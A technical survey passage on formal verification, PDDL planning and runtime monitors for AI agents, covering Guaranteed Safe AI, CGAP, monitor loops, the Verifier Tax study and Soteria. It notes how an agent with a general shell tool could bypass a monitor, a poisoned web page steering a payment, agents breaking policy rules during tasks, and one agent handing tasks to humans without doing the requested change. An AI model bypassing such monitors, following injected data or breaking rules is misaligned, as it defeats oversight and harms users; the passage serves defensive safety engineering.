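The gap between a description and the world is also central to a wider dispute about AI safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss serious failures. They note that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, after months of testing. They want such systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components:

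- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world and how uncertain those effects are;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the safety specification according to the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The AI system itself can remain impossible to interpret, because the verifier has to approve its outputs before they affect the world.

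In the clean-up, the actions' effects are the world model, and the rule that a copy must always exist is a safety specification. A validator can serve as the verifier. PDDL does not strictly separate these components, because the precondition of `delete` combines a fact about the disk with two of the owner's rules. Dalrymple and colleagues describe automated planners as systems that can verify themselves, because they produce plans that reach a goal and satisfy a safety specification. They add that classical planners can use only world models in which every outcome is certain and every fact is either true or false.

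Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof that people can read and check). The original clean-up domain allows a level-10 proof of the rule about copies, since deletion requires a backup and no action removes one. But the proof is only about the domain, so it remains valid on the machine with the synchronised folder even though it doesn't protect the files there.

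### Whether anyone can write the world model

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the proposal promises safety in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. But according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the verification did not cover the rest. He also argues that the most serious threats from AI involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail; in 2022, a leading simulation covered twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

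In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only replaces one problem with another, because the people who write it must then show that it matches reality closely enough. He would prefer them to spend that time examining specific threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to part of this by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets other people examine them. A guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, the bound is 94% for the six-step clean-up and 74% for the 30 steps that ten files need. However, ε is hard to estimate. An author who had not noticed the synchronised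 folder would choose a value that was far too low.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because people might not be able to read or check a model that accurate. They acknowledge that accuracy and readability may conflict when a model has to describe human behaviour. In such cases, they suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. A planner would have to do this for an owner who may approve or refuse.

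Ammann (2025) argues in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model does not have to be exact if what really happens is always among the possibilities it allows. For example, the clean-up could treat every file changed since its last verified backup as having no backup. This would block some harmless deletions but prevent the loss of the owner's latest edits. Ammann suggests deciding whether a virus can infect people by checking each of its proteins against those on the surface of human cells, without simulating a whole body. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

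How hard verification is depends on what it has to prove, as the argument about machines that make DNA illustrates. The critics attack the idea of proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a system that limits the risk from any given sequence, but they also suggest a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In the discussion under Ammann's essay, their co-author Steve Omohundro defended a version in which experts approve a list of safe sequences and the machine makes nothing else. Checking a sequence against the list is easy because the experts made the difficult judgements when they wrote it. The condition `(deletable ?f)` protects files in the same way.

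In the same discussion, a commenter who appears to be Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring a system for anomalies would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. Monitoring is useful when the guarantee depends on a world model, because it can reveal that the model is wrong. But the objection is a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe", which suggests more than a guarantee that holds only if the model is right.

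The British research agency ARIA is spending £59 million on a related programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. One of the programme's original aims was a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. By May 2026, in a programme thesis also called *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considered a timely international consensus less likely. The programme had by then moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to tools for modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

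The two sides agree more than their essays' titles suggest. The comment attributed to Hatfield-Dodds accepts that the approach suits well-understood, closed domains. Ammann recommends it for problems such as managing electrical grids. He does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. PDDL mostly illustrates the closed case. An author can list the files, actions and effects of the clean-up, prove that the agent cannot lose a file according to that list, and test the list on a disk. The free text of an approval request is an open case. The fixed form avoids the need to define what makes a message misleading, but an agent whose job is to write emails needs free text.

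## Planning an agent's tool calls from a catalogue

A program can list the files for the clean-up before the planner starts, but many agents have to plan before they have such information. Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The forecast tool needs coordinates and a calendar date, which two other tools supply. The problem file can't include the coordinates of Nice, because the agent learns them only from the lookup. Listing every value the lookup could return would not help either, since PDDL needs a finite and preferably small set of objects.

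*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes CGAP, a method that leaves input values out of the specification and plans only with facts about which inputs the agent has. A language model chooses the values later, one call at a time, and a program checks each call before it runs.

### From tool schemas to actions

An agent's catalogue lists its tools. Each entry has a description in ordinary language and a schema that names the tool's inputs. CGAP compiles each entry into an action by fixed rules, without a language model. The action requires the tool's inputs to be available and makes its outputs available. For the weather tools, the result looks roughly like this in PDDL:

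```
(:action lookup-city
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (available city)
  :effect (and (available lat) (available lon)))

(:action resolve-date
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (available day)
  :effect (available date))

(:action forecast-1
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (available lat) (available lon)
    (available date))
  :effect (success r1))
```

The availability fact `(available lat)` is true when the agent has a source for some latitude, such as the user's message or a tool's response. It does not record which city the latitude belongs to, so the number of availability facts depends on the catalogue, not on how many cities the user mentions.

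For a tool c with required inputs In(c) and possible outputs Out(c), the compiled action a has:

- pre(a) = {available(p) : p in In(c)} ∪ K_pre
- add(a) = {available(p) : p in Out(c)} ∪ K_add
- del(a) = K_del

The three K sets are optional annotations that a person writes, such as "sending a message requires cellular service". Without them, no action removes a fact.

Schemas for tool calls always name the inputs but often not the outputs. If a schema doesn't describe the outputs, the compiler infers them from the tool's documentation or name. From `find_order_by_email`, for example, it would infer an output called `order`. Names have to match exactly, so a tool that returns `lat` does not supply an input called `latitude` unless someone has listed the two as equivalent.

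The language model supplies the goals by naming one operation for each result the user asked for, here three forecasts, and citing the words in the request that call for it. It does not list the lookups. Each requested result gets its own copy of the action, from `forecast-1` to `forecast-3`, and only that copy can make the corresponding `success` fact true. Otherwise a single forecast would satisfy all three goals. The model writes much less than in systems where it must write a whole PDDL file, but it can still misread the request.

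### From five planned actions to seven calls

`city` and `day` are available at the start because the user mentioned them. CGAP uses breadth-first search and finds a plan with five actions: one city lookup, one date resolution and three forecasts. One lookup is enough because it makes a latitude available, and the planner does not distinguish between latitudes.

A language model then works through the plan. At each step it can carry out the next action, insert supporting calls before it, or stop and ask the user. For each argument, the model points to a passage in the conversation or a field in an earlier response. The runtime, an ordinary program, copies or converts the value found there, so the model never writes the value itself.

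| Call | In the plan? | Source of the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up Paris | Yes | The request |
| 2. Resolve "next Monday" | Yes | The request |
| 3. Forecast for Paris on Monday | Yes | Calls 1 and 2 |
| 4. Look up Nice | Added | The request |
| 5. Forecast for Nice on Monday | Yes | Calls 4 and 2 |
| 6. Resolve "Tuesday" | Added | The request |
| 7. Forecast for Nice on Tuesday | Yes | Calls 4 and 6 |

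After call 3, the preconditions of the second forecast are true, but the only recorded coordinates are for Paris, so the language model proposes inserting a lookup for Nice. The runtime accepts an insertion if it has at most four actions, each action could help produce something required for a pending result, and the whole remaining plan is still valid afterwards. An insertion cannot add, drop or reorder the requested forecasts.

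No rule requires the language model to propose the lookup. If it used the coordinates of Paris for a forecast in Nice, the tool call could still pass every check made before it runs. A second language-model call compares the result with the request only after the tool has run, and should then reject a forecast for the wrong city. A wrong forecast does little harm at that point, but if the tool deletes a file or sends money, the rejection comes too late to prevent the action.

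If the user then changes Tuesday to Wednesday, the agent needs only two more calls, one to resolve the date and one to get the new forecast, because the coordinates of Nice are still on record.

### What the runtime guarantees

Shrestha and colleagues prove several properties that hold whatever the language models propose:

- The preconditions of every call were true in the runtime's record when the agent made it.
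- Every argument comes from the user's words, an earlier successful response or a default that the developer configured.
- Every result marked as complete has its own successful call, which passed the check afterwards.
- A turn ends after at most 32 decisions and 67 language-model calls, provided that every call returns or times out.

An argument with a recorded source can still be wrong, as in the example of Nice, and the check afterwards can accept a wrong result. The agent's final message to the user is free text, so it may also misreport what the agent did.

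If CGAP reports that no plan exists, no sequence of calls that passes the runtime's checks can complete the request. But this holds only for the catalogue as compiled. If the lookup returned `latitude` and the forecast required `lat`, the planner would report that a forecast was impossible, although a person would see that the `latitude` value could be passed as `lat`.

The search also stops after 2,048 states, and reaching this limit does not prove that no plan exists. With only the actions shown above, and one copy of `forecast` for each result, the search goes through 2ⁿ + 2 states before it reaches the goal for a request for n forecasts. That is 10 states for three forecasts and 2,050 for eleven, so the search would fail on eleven forecasts even though the plan is obvious. A heuristic that counts the missing results would avoid this. In the experiments, 11% of turns ended either with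 a report that no plan exists or at the limit, and Shrestha and colleagues did not measure how often each occurred.

### Results on four benchmarks

The experiments compared CGAP with a plain agent that has the same tools and chooses its calls one at a time. They used samples of 120 ToolSandbox scenarios, 250 ComplexFuncBench travel requests and 200 BFCL conversations. They also used all 114 tasks of τ²-bench retail, in which a simulated customer wants to cancel, change or return orders. Each system attempted every task three times. The table gives the plain agent's score, then CGAP's. ToolSandbox scores include partial credit. On the other three benchmarks, a task counts as solved if at least two of the three attempts succeed.

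| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 52.3 → 81.2 | 58.6 → 83.1 | 72.4 → 86.3 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 47.6 → 58.0 | 53.2 → 64.0 | 60.8 → 66.0 |
| BFCL | 34.0 → 52.0 | 48.0 → 62.0 | 56.5 → 62.5 |
| τ²-bench retail | 47.4 → 61.4 | 33.3 → 44.7 | 64.9 → 73.7 |

The largest gain, 28.9 points, was on ToolSandbox, and it also relied most on manual work. ToolSandbox simulates a phone on which some tools work only with certain settings, and it is the only benchmark for which Shrestha and colleagues wrote annotations about such conditions. On the scenarios that depend on settings, gpt-oss-20b scored 62.8 as a plain agent, 79.6 when its prompt included the annotated rules as sentences, and 98.4 with CGAP. So knowing the rules accounts for about half of the gain on these scenarios, and the rest comes from how CGAP uses them.

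CGAP also helped in scenarios where the tool needed for a request was missing and the agent should have said so. It raised gpt-oss-20b's score on these scenarios from 34.2 to 63.6, but the agent still handled many of the impossible requests badly.

With gpt-oss-20b, CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens per task as the plain agent on the three benchmarks where Shrestha and colleagues report totals. Extra computation alone does not explain the gains, because a plain agent that spent a similar number of tokens checking its own work improved by only 3 to 5 points on each benchmark.

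### How much the planner contributes

To isolate the planner's contribution, Shrestha and colleagues replaced it and left the rest of CGAP unchanged. In one version, the language model received the compiled actions and wrote the plan, and it could correct an invalid plan once. In the other, a program worked backwards from the requested results through a graph showing which tools supply which inputs. Like the delete relaxation, this dependency graph leaves out everything that actions remove. The table shows how many points CGAP lost with each replacement.

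| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b writes the plan | Qwen3-32B writes the plan | GPT-5 mini writes the plan | Dependency graph, with gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 16.8 | 11.8 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 4.4 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| BFCL | 10.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| τ²-bench retail | 7.9 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

When GPT-5 mini wrote the plans itself instead of using the planner, its loss was clearly more than chance only on ToolSandbox. Even there, it kept about 9 of the 13.9 points it had gained over the plain agent. Most of its improvement must therefore come from other parts of CGAP, such as the separate goal for each result and the checks on every call. The study did not test any of the largest commercial models, for which the planner might matter even less.

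The weaker models often failed to write a valid plan. After the one correction allowed, 23% of turns with gpt-oss-20b and 19% with Qwen3-32B still ended with an invalid plan, compared with 4% for GPT-5 mini. Some of these failures are due to the strict limit of one correction. But even on tasks where gpt-oss-20b never produced an invalid plan, CGAP with search scored 9.8 points higher, partly because the language model's plans changed settings unnecessarily or in a poor order.

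The dependency graph did almost as well as search on three benchmarks, where no compiled action removes a fact. Search had a clear advantage only on the ToolSandbox scenarios that depend on settings, where it scored 8.9 points higher. For example, cellular service on the simulated phone cannot be switched on in low-battery mode. If a user wants to send a message and then save power, a planner that ignores removed facts may switch on low-battery mode too early. For a catalogue of tools that only look things up, a dependency graph is simpler and probably good enough.

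Other recent systems leave more of the planning to the language model. *HyperAgent* (2026) derives similar links between the outputs of some tools and the inputs of others, but describes them in a prompt and has a language model divide the request into subtasks. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026) uses one fixed dependency graph to estimate how useful each possible next call would be. With a language model making the estimates, the method beat a standard way of retrieving tools from the same graph in all six settings, by 8.3 points on average, but an exact calculation that people could audit did not. A correct graph can therefore be useful even when a language model reads it, but then only a check on the resulting plan can guarantee that the calls can be made in that order.

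### Rules that the planning model leaves out

In CGAP's retail test, the planner did not enforce the shop's policy, because the planning model contained none of the policy's rules. The language model received the policy as text, and the shop's tools rejected calls that broke rules about an order's status, such as a request to cancel an order that was no longer pending. If a tool had carried out such a call, nothing in the planning model would have stopped the planner from using it. Success in this test depends mainly on whether the final database matches the reference, so the score does not show how often the agent tried something forbidden.

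*LEANGUARD* (2026) measures compliance separately. Its 45 rules encode the parts of the policies that a program can enforce. They cover 43 tools in the retail, airline and telecom versions of τ²-bench, and block calls that break policy.

Shrestha and colleagues also did not test CGAP against attacks and do not claim that it protects against them. Requiring every argument to have a source does not stop every attack, because a tool's response counts as a source and an attacker may have written part of it. If a web page contains a false account number in the expected field, the runtime can trace the number to that page and still send money to the attacker. But the runtime also applies any authorisation rules the developer supplies, so a list of permitted accounts could prevent this payment.

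### Interface graphs and predicates in ordinary language

An agent that operates an app through its screens has a different planning problem, because the screens are largely known in advance. *Agent+P* (Ma, Xiao and Ye, 2025) analyses an Android app's code to build a graph of its screens and the taps that lead from one to another. Its PDDL domain has a single action, `navigate`, which requires the app to be at one screen and the graph to connect that screen to the next. A language model picks the target screen, a planner finds the shortest route, and the agent follows it. When a tap leads somewhere unexpected, the system corrects the graph.

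The tests used apps from the AndroidWorld benchmark on which earlier agents had failed most often. Agent+P raised the success rate of OpenAI's computer-using agent from 58% to 63% and that of the T3A agent from 24% to 39%. The T3A comparison may not be exact, because the unrounded rates match different task totals, 9 of 37 without Agent+P and 17 of 44 with it.

Ma and colleagues also report that T3A's success rate fell to 25% when breadth-first search replaced the PDDL planner. This is surprising, because breadth-first search also finds a shortest route when every tap counts equally. The variant probably used the search results differently, so the drop is weak evidence for PDDL itself. T3A handles only one target screen at a time, and pop-ups can make a plan fail. The domain has no conditions about permission, so a button that deletes an account is represented like any other connection between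 two screens.

Two other methods keep track of individual things without listing them in advance. *Open-World Planning via Lifted Regression with LLM-Inferred Affordances for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for household tasks that works backwards from the goal by regression, which the compiler TCORE also uses for constraints. For an action a and a subgoal s, the planner calculates (s − add(a)) ∪ pre(a) if a does not remove anything in s. For example, if the goal is a clean plate `?p`, then before the cleaning action the agent must hold `?p`, and there must be some `?x` that can clean it. When the agent sees a table, an apple and a sink, it asks a language model which of them could serve as `?x`.

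The variable `?p` refers to the same plate throughout, so the agent cleans the plate it picks up. In the weather example, a variable for the city would similarly link each forecast to the right lookup, a step CGAP leaves to the language model. If the language model is wrong about what can clean a plate, the action fails and the agent tries something else, but an agent that deletes files should not use this kind of trial and error to learn which backups are good.

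A later version, described in *Natural Language PDDL (NL-PDDL) for Open-world Goal-oriented Commonsense Regression Planning* (Liu, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026), uses predicates written in ordinary language. A language model decides whether one description implies another, for example whether toasting bread achieves the goal of heating it. The planner also works out what the agent still has to observe. Ordinary-language predicates suit users who cannot write PDDL, but they make the meaning of a condition depend on a language model's judgement. For a rule such as "the owner has approved this deletion", a predicate that a program sets is safer.

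### What to annotate by hand, and how coarse the facts may be

The easiest way to improve a catalogue is to give inputs and outputs consistent names. If one tool uses `id` for an order and another uses it for a customer, the compiler treats them as the same input, and the planner may return a plan that cannot work. Calling them `order_id` and `customer_id` avoids this. A tool that returns a single unnamed value needs a hand-written field name, as some ToolSandbox tools did. With good names, most links between lookups need no further annotation.

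Changes to settings and other side effects do need annotations, because input and output schemas do not describe them. In particular, the author should list what each tool makes false, since this is where search did better than a dependency graph. The owner's rules also need annotations, unless the tools enforce them. For their system, which checks plans against written policies, He and colleagues spent a few hours on each of three benchmarks, mostly reading the policies and checking the generated rules. When they later audited the results, they still found missing and wrongly encoded rules.

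Annotating very large catalogues by hand is impractical. *ParaAgent* (2026) had language models vote on the dependencies among 50,011 tools, which produced about 43,000 necessary links and 104,000 that may vary with the task. Such votes can help an agent find useful tools, but a wrong link can make a possible task look impossible, and a missing one can let an action run too early. Someone should therefore still check the links that lead to irreversible actions.

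The remaining choice is whether a fact should name the object it concerns. Suppose the clean-up tools were in such a catalogue, with `delete` requiring a path, a backup number and an approval number. For a request to delete `f1` and `f2`, CGAP's planner would return one backup, one approval request and two deletions. The approval for `f1` makes an approval number available, which also satisfies the precondition for deleting `f2`. The language model might add the missing backup and approval request, as it added the lookup for Nice, but the planning model does not require them.

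The author can reduce this risk by making each deletion also remove the availability facts for the approval and backup numbers. The plan then has six actions again. However, the owner can no longer approve both files in advance, and the agent could still obtain an approval for `f1` and use it on `f2`. The original domain prevents that mix-up because `(approved f1)` names the file. To combine the two approaches, an agent can plan with availability facts until it has found the files, and a program can then write an ordinary problem file that lists them by name. The deletion tool should also refuse an approval number that belongs to another file.

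Coarse facts, which do not identify a particular object, are acceptable for tools that only read, because an agent that fetches a forecast for the wrong city can correct the mistake with one more call. An approval, a payment or the existence of a backup needs a fact about the particular object.

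## Blocking unsafe tool calls while the agent runs

A runtime monitor can use a PDDL specification to test whether a tool call is allowed, predict what it will change, and run a planner to check whether the agent could still finish its task afterwards.

### The monitor's loop

Suppose `f1` has an approval but no backup, and the agent asks the deletion tool to remove `/home/ana/cache.bin`. The monitor then goes through these steps:

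1. Translate the call into a ground action, here `(delete f1)`. Two paths can lead to the same file, so the monitor follows any links before it looks up the file's name. It blocks calls that match no ground action.
2. Update the facts on which the action depends, for example by comparing the backup with the original again.
3. Test the precondition in the current state. Then calculate the next state from the action's effects and test the constraints there.
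4. Optionally, ask a planner whether a plan from that next state to the goal exists.
5. Run the tool, or block the call and tell the agent why.
6. Observe the new state and compare it with the calculated one.
7. Continue from the observed state. If it differs from the prediction, make a new plan or ask the owner.

In this case, the monitor stops at step 3 and reports that `(backed-up f1)` is false. The agent can then make a backup and try again.

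Step 3 calculates the next state because a harmful call can still meet its preconditions. For example, when an agent tries to purge the backup of a deleted file, only the calculated state breaks the `always` constraint. For constraints about the past, such as `sometime-before`, the monitor must record which conditions have already held.

Step 6 detects when a tool does not do what the domain describes. If the backup tool reports success but the drive holds no copy, the monitor leaves `(backed-up f1)` false and blocks the later deletion. *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (Petruzzellis, Cornelio and Lio, 2025) uses the same comparison for a robot in a simulated kitchen, checking the state predicted from a PDDL description against what the robot's camera shows after each action. Because this check runs after the action, it cannot prevent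 damage the action itself does, so steps 2 to 4 have to detect anything that makes a deletion unsafe.

### Every consequential call has to pass through the monitor

A monitor can guarantee that no file disappears without a backup only if the agent can't delete files without going through it. An agent with a general command-line tool can bypass the monitor, because a single command can delete a whole folder. The developer can remove that tool, replace it with narrower ones, or set the operating system's permissions so that only the monitor's process can delete anything. The tools should also be blocked from running if the monitor has crashed.

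The agent must also have no access to the monitor's domain file, table of file names or log. This is especially important if the agent's job is to delete files. Read-only calls don't need to go through the monitor if they return nothing confidential and no later check depends on them.

The monitor also has to handle calls one at a time. Suppose `f1` is on the disk, backed up and approved. The agent may delete `f1`, because a backup exists, or purge the backup, because the original exists. If the agent submits both calls together and the monitor checks them before either tool runs, both pass and the file is lost. If the monitor updates the state after the first call, it blocks the second. The same applies when several agents work on one disk.

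### An allowed call that makes the goal unreachable

Suppose backups go through a service that the owner wants closed at the end of the job. The author adds a predicate without arguments, `(service-open)`, which is true at the start, and this action:

```
(:action close-backup-service
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (service-open)
  :effect (not (service-open)))
```

`back-up` now also requires `(service-open)`, and no action opens the service again. The goal is to have both files off the disk and the service closed. A shortest plan has seven steps, and the agent must make both backups before it closes the service. A monitor that looks only one step ahead cannot tell when closing is too early:

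| When the agent closes the service | Precondition | A copy of each file exists | Goal still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| As its first action | True | Yes | **No** |
| After backing up only `f1` | True | Yes | **No** |
| After backing up both files | True | Yes | Yes |

If the agent closes the service first, it can't make backups, so the monitor blocks every deletion and the agent can only request approvals. The agent has broken no rules and both files are safe, but somebody has to restart the service before the job can continue. Of the 50 states the agent can now reach, 16 are dead ends of this kind, namely those in which the service is closed and at least one file on the disk has no backup.

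The author could prevent this with a precondition that allows closing the service only when every file on the disk has a backup. It takes almost no compute to check, but it is too strict if the disk also holds a file the owner wants to keep but does not need backed up. Whether closing is too early depends on the goal, which a precondition does not take into account.

Rules about later actions cause a similar problem. If another owner requires the agent to reopen the service after closing it, but the agent has no tool to do so, closing the service guarantees a violation. A one-step monitor still allows the call and reports the violation only at the end. Dantas and colleagues describe this as a general limit of runtime monitors, which cannot judge the safety of actions the agent has not yet chosen.

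### Asking a planner before each call

To look further ahead, the monitor gives a planner the calculated next state as the initial state, with the same domain and goal. If the planner proves that no plan exists, the monitor blocks the call. In the example, the planner does not have to search. No action adds `(service-open)`, so no action can add `(backed-up f1)`, and the delete relaxation gives the goal an infinite value.

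A monitor that allows only calls after which a plan still exists keeps the agent out of dead ends, provided that the task is solvable at the start, the specification is correct, and nothing but the agent changes the disk. The agent may still fail to finish, for example by requesting the same approval over and over, so it also needs a limit on the number of calls.

If the planner runs out of time, the monitor could reasonably allow calls that the agent can undo and ask the owner about the rest.

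The monitor can avoid many searches by keeping the last plan it found. If the agent takes the next step of that plan, the remaining steps are still a valid plan. If the agent does something else, a validator can quickly check whether the old plan works from the new state, and the planner has to run only if the old plan fails.

For the lookahead, the planner should assume that the owner will agree. In the safer version of the clean-up, only the owner's answer makes `(approved f1)` true, so without this assumption the planner would find no plan until the owner answered, and the monitor would block even the agent's first backup. The precondition check in step 3 must still use the owner's actual answer.

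Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which also looks ahead, but without PDDL, by learning from earlier runs how likely an agent is to break a rule soon. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agents completed about 80% of their tasks. It needs a record of earlier runs and provides only probabilities, but nobody has to describe the effects of every action.

### Repairing a plan after something changes

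*LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) implements most of this loop for two-armed robots. The planner LAMA uses a fixed PDDL domain to find a plan, which VAL then checks. LOGIV then builds a graph that records which action supplies each condition a later action needs. For a bridge made of blocks, for example, placing the supports supplies a condition for laying the beam.

Before each action, a vision-language model analyzes the scene, and the system checks the action's preconditions. After the action, the system checks its effects and whether the conditions needed for the remaining actions still hold. For example, if the robot knocks over a support while picking up the beam, the system detects the problem even though the pickup succeeded. If the system cannot determine whether a fact is true, it checks the scene again up to three times and then stops.

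LOGIV repairs the plan without discarding the steps that still work. In the clean-up, suppose both files have a backup and an approval, only the two deletions remain, and the backup of `f2` disappears. The repair goes like this:

1. Keep the two deletions and work backwards from the goal to find what must be true before them. Both files must be on the disk, backed up and approved.
2. Compare this with the observed state. Only `(backed-up f2)` is missing.
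3. Ask the planner for steps that supply it, here `(back-up f2)`.
4. Have VAL check the combined plan of one backup and two deletions from the observed state.

The owner does not have to approve the deletions again. If VAL finds that a kept step fails, LOGIV replaces that step and the unfinished steps that depend on it. The method does not always find a repair, even when one exists.

Lu and colleagues tested LOGIV on 20 simulated tasks with three programs that control the robot's movements. When they deliberately disturbed the scene, LOGIV raised the success rate by 10 to 28 percentage points over the control program alone. It also outperformed three other recovery methods in all six comparisons, but its lead over the best of them was only 2 to 5 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from having some recovery method, and less from using LOGIV in particular. Without the VAL check on repaired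 plans, success fell from 60% to 57% in one set of 100 runs, a drop that could be due to chance.

On real robots, 17 of 30 trials succeeded with LOGIV and 12 of 30 without it, again a difference that chance could explain. When the task was plugging in a network cable, successes rose only from 2 to 3 in ten, mostly because the robot aligned the plug but could not push it in, which a better plan doesn't fix.

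### The Verifier Tax study

A monitor that only blocks calls may leave an agent unable to work out its next step. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) measured how often agents complete a task without breaking any rules. The study tested two fairly small open-weight language models on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. Each combination of task, model and agent design ran three times, for a total of 2,970 runs.

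In one design, the agent's calls went straight to the tools. In the other two, the same language model also wrote a plan and acted as a verifier, which could reject each call before it ran. One of these verifiers had the written policy in its instructions for judging calls. The table compares that design with the one without a verifier, as percentages of all runs:

| Language model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
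|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

In the study, the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. In many of the runs counted as completed, agents broke the rules on the way to the goal. Agents with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which is the "tax" in the title.

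The 94% comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where a separate audit of the logs still found a violation in nearly all of the completed runs. One missed violation is enough to make a run unsafe, but the gap is so large that the verifier probably missed many of the violations the audit found. A language model acting as verifier can make such mistakes. A program that tests exact conditions detects any that are false, though it can still miss violations that no condition covers.

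The verifier also did not cause the low rate of safe completion. The rate was already between 0% and 2.6% without the verifier, and adding it left the rate unchanged or slightly higher in all four rows of the table. Blocking therefore did little to help these agents finish safely.

The agents seldom completed the task after the verifier blocked a call for safety reasons, though there were few such cases. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 8 of 25 cases on airline tasks and 0 of 3 on retail tasks. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through, so it did not strictly enforce the rules. This happened in only 28 runs and hardly affected the totals.

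### Guarded plans in Soteria

Soteria combines a monitor with a plan that shows the agent how to continue after a tool call is blocked. Each plan is a graph of stages. Moving from one stage to the next involves at most one tool call, and a condition called a guard determines which branch the agent takes. In a plan for cancelling a flight, the agent looks up the reservation and calculates how many hours have passed since the booking. It cancels the flight if at most 24 hours have passed and refuses otherwise.

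A language model writes the plan, and the automated verifier Dafny tries to prove three things about it before any tool runs:

- **Every call meets the tool's precondition.** Let Σ(s) be everything known about the plan's variables at stage s, g the guard, and P the tool's precondition. Dafny must prove that Σ(s) and g together imply P.
- **The plan cannot get stuck.** At each stage with guards g₁, …, gₙ, Σ(s) must imply that at least one of them is true. If the plan cancelled bookings up to 24 hours old and refused those over 48 hours old, it would have no branch for a booking made 30 hours ago, and Dafny would reject it.
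- **Every path follows the policy.** Dafny reasons about a record of all calls, with their order, arguments and results. The record also shows which tools contributed to each value, so a rule can require a refund amount to come from a reservation lookup.

If a check fails, the language model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. To keep plans short, it can reuse verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. In one test, Soteria fully verified 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans and 38 of 60 without them. The plans cannot contain loops, and the proofs assume that the tools behave as described.

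He and colleagues do not use PDDL because, they say, planners such as those in LLM+P describe states only with predicates, without richer data types, and enforce nothing at run time. The cancellation plan also has to branch on a number that the agent learns only when a tool returns it, which a classical PDDL plan cannot do.

The monitor adds each proposed call to the record of the run and checks whether the call would break a rule. In the usual mode, the agent sees the rest of the plan but may make any call that passes this check. In a strict mode, it may make only the calls that the plan allows at that stage. If Soteria ran the clean-up with the rules about backups and approvals, the usual mode would let the agent close the backup service too early, while the strict mode would block that call. But the strict mode also blocks harmless calls, such as looking up a second reservation that the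 customer mentioned.

### What Soteria's results measure

The tests covered 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and the command line. He and colleagues compared Soteria with an agent without guardrails and with three existing guardrail systems, using four language models. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task without breaking a rule. The table gives the best success rate among the other four methods, then Soteria's:

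| Language model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. Soteria's conformance, the share of runs without a violation, was 100% in every setting, while no other method exceeded 93%.

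The 100% follows largely from the scoring method, which uses the same rules that the monitor enforces. He and colleagues validated these rules by hand (24 for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon) and were still correcting them when they audited the results. The score therefore shows that the monitor worked as intended, but not that the rules cover the whole policy.

The improvements in success are more informative. The largest, for Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, is mainly due to the plans. Without guardrails, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with 100% under Soteria.

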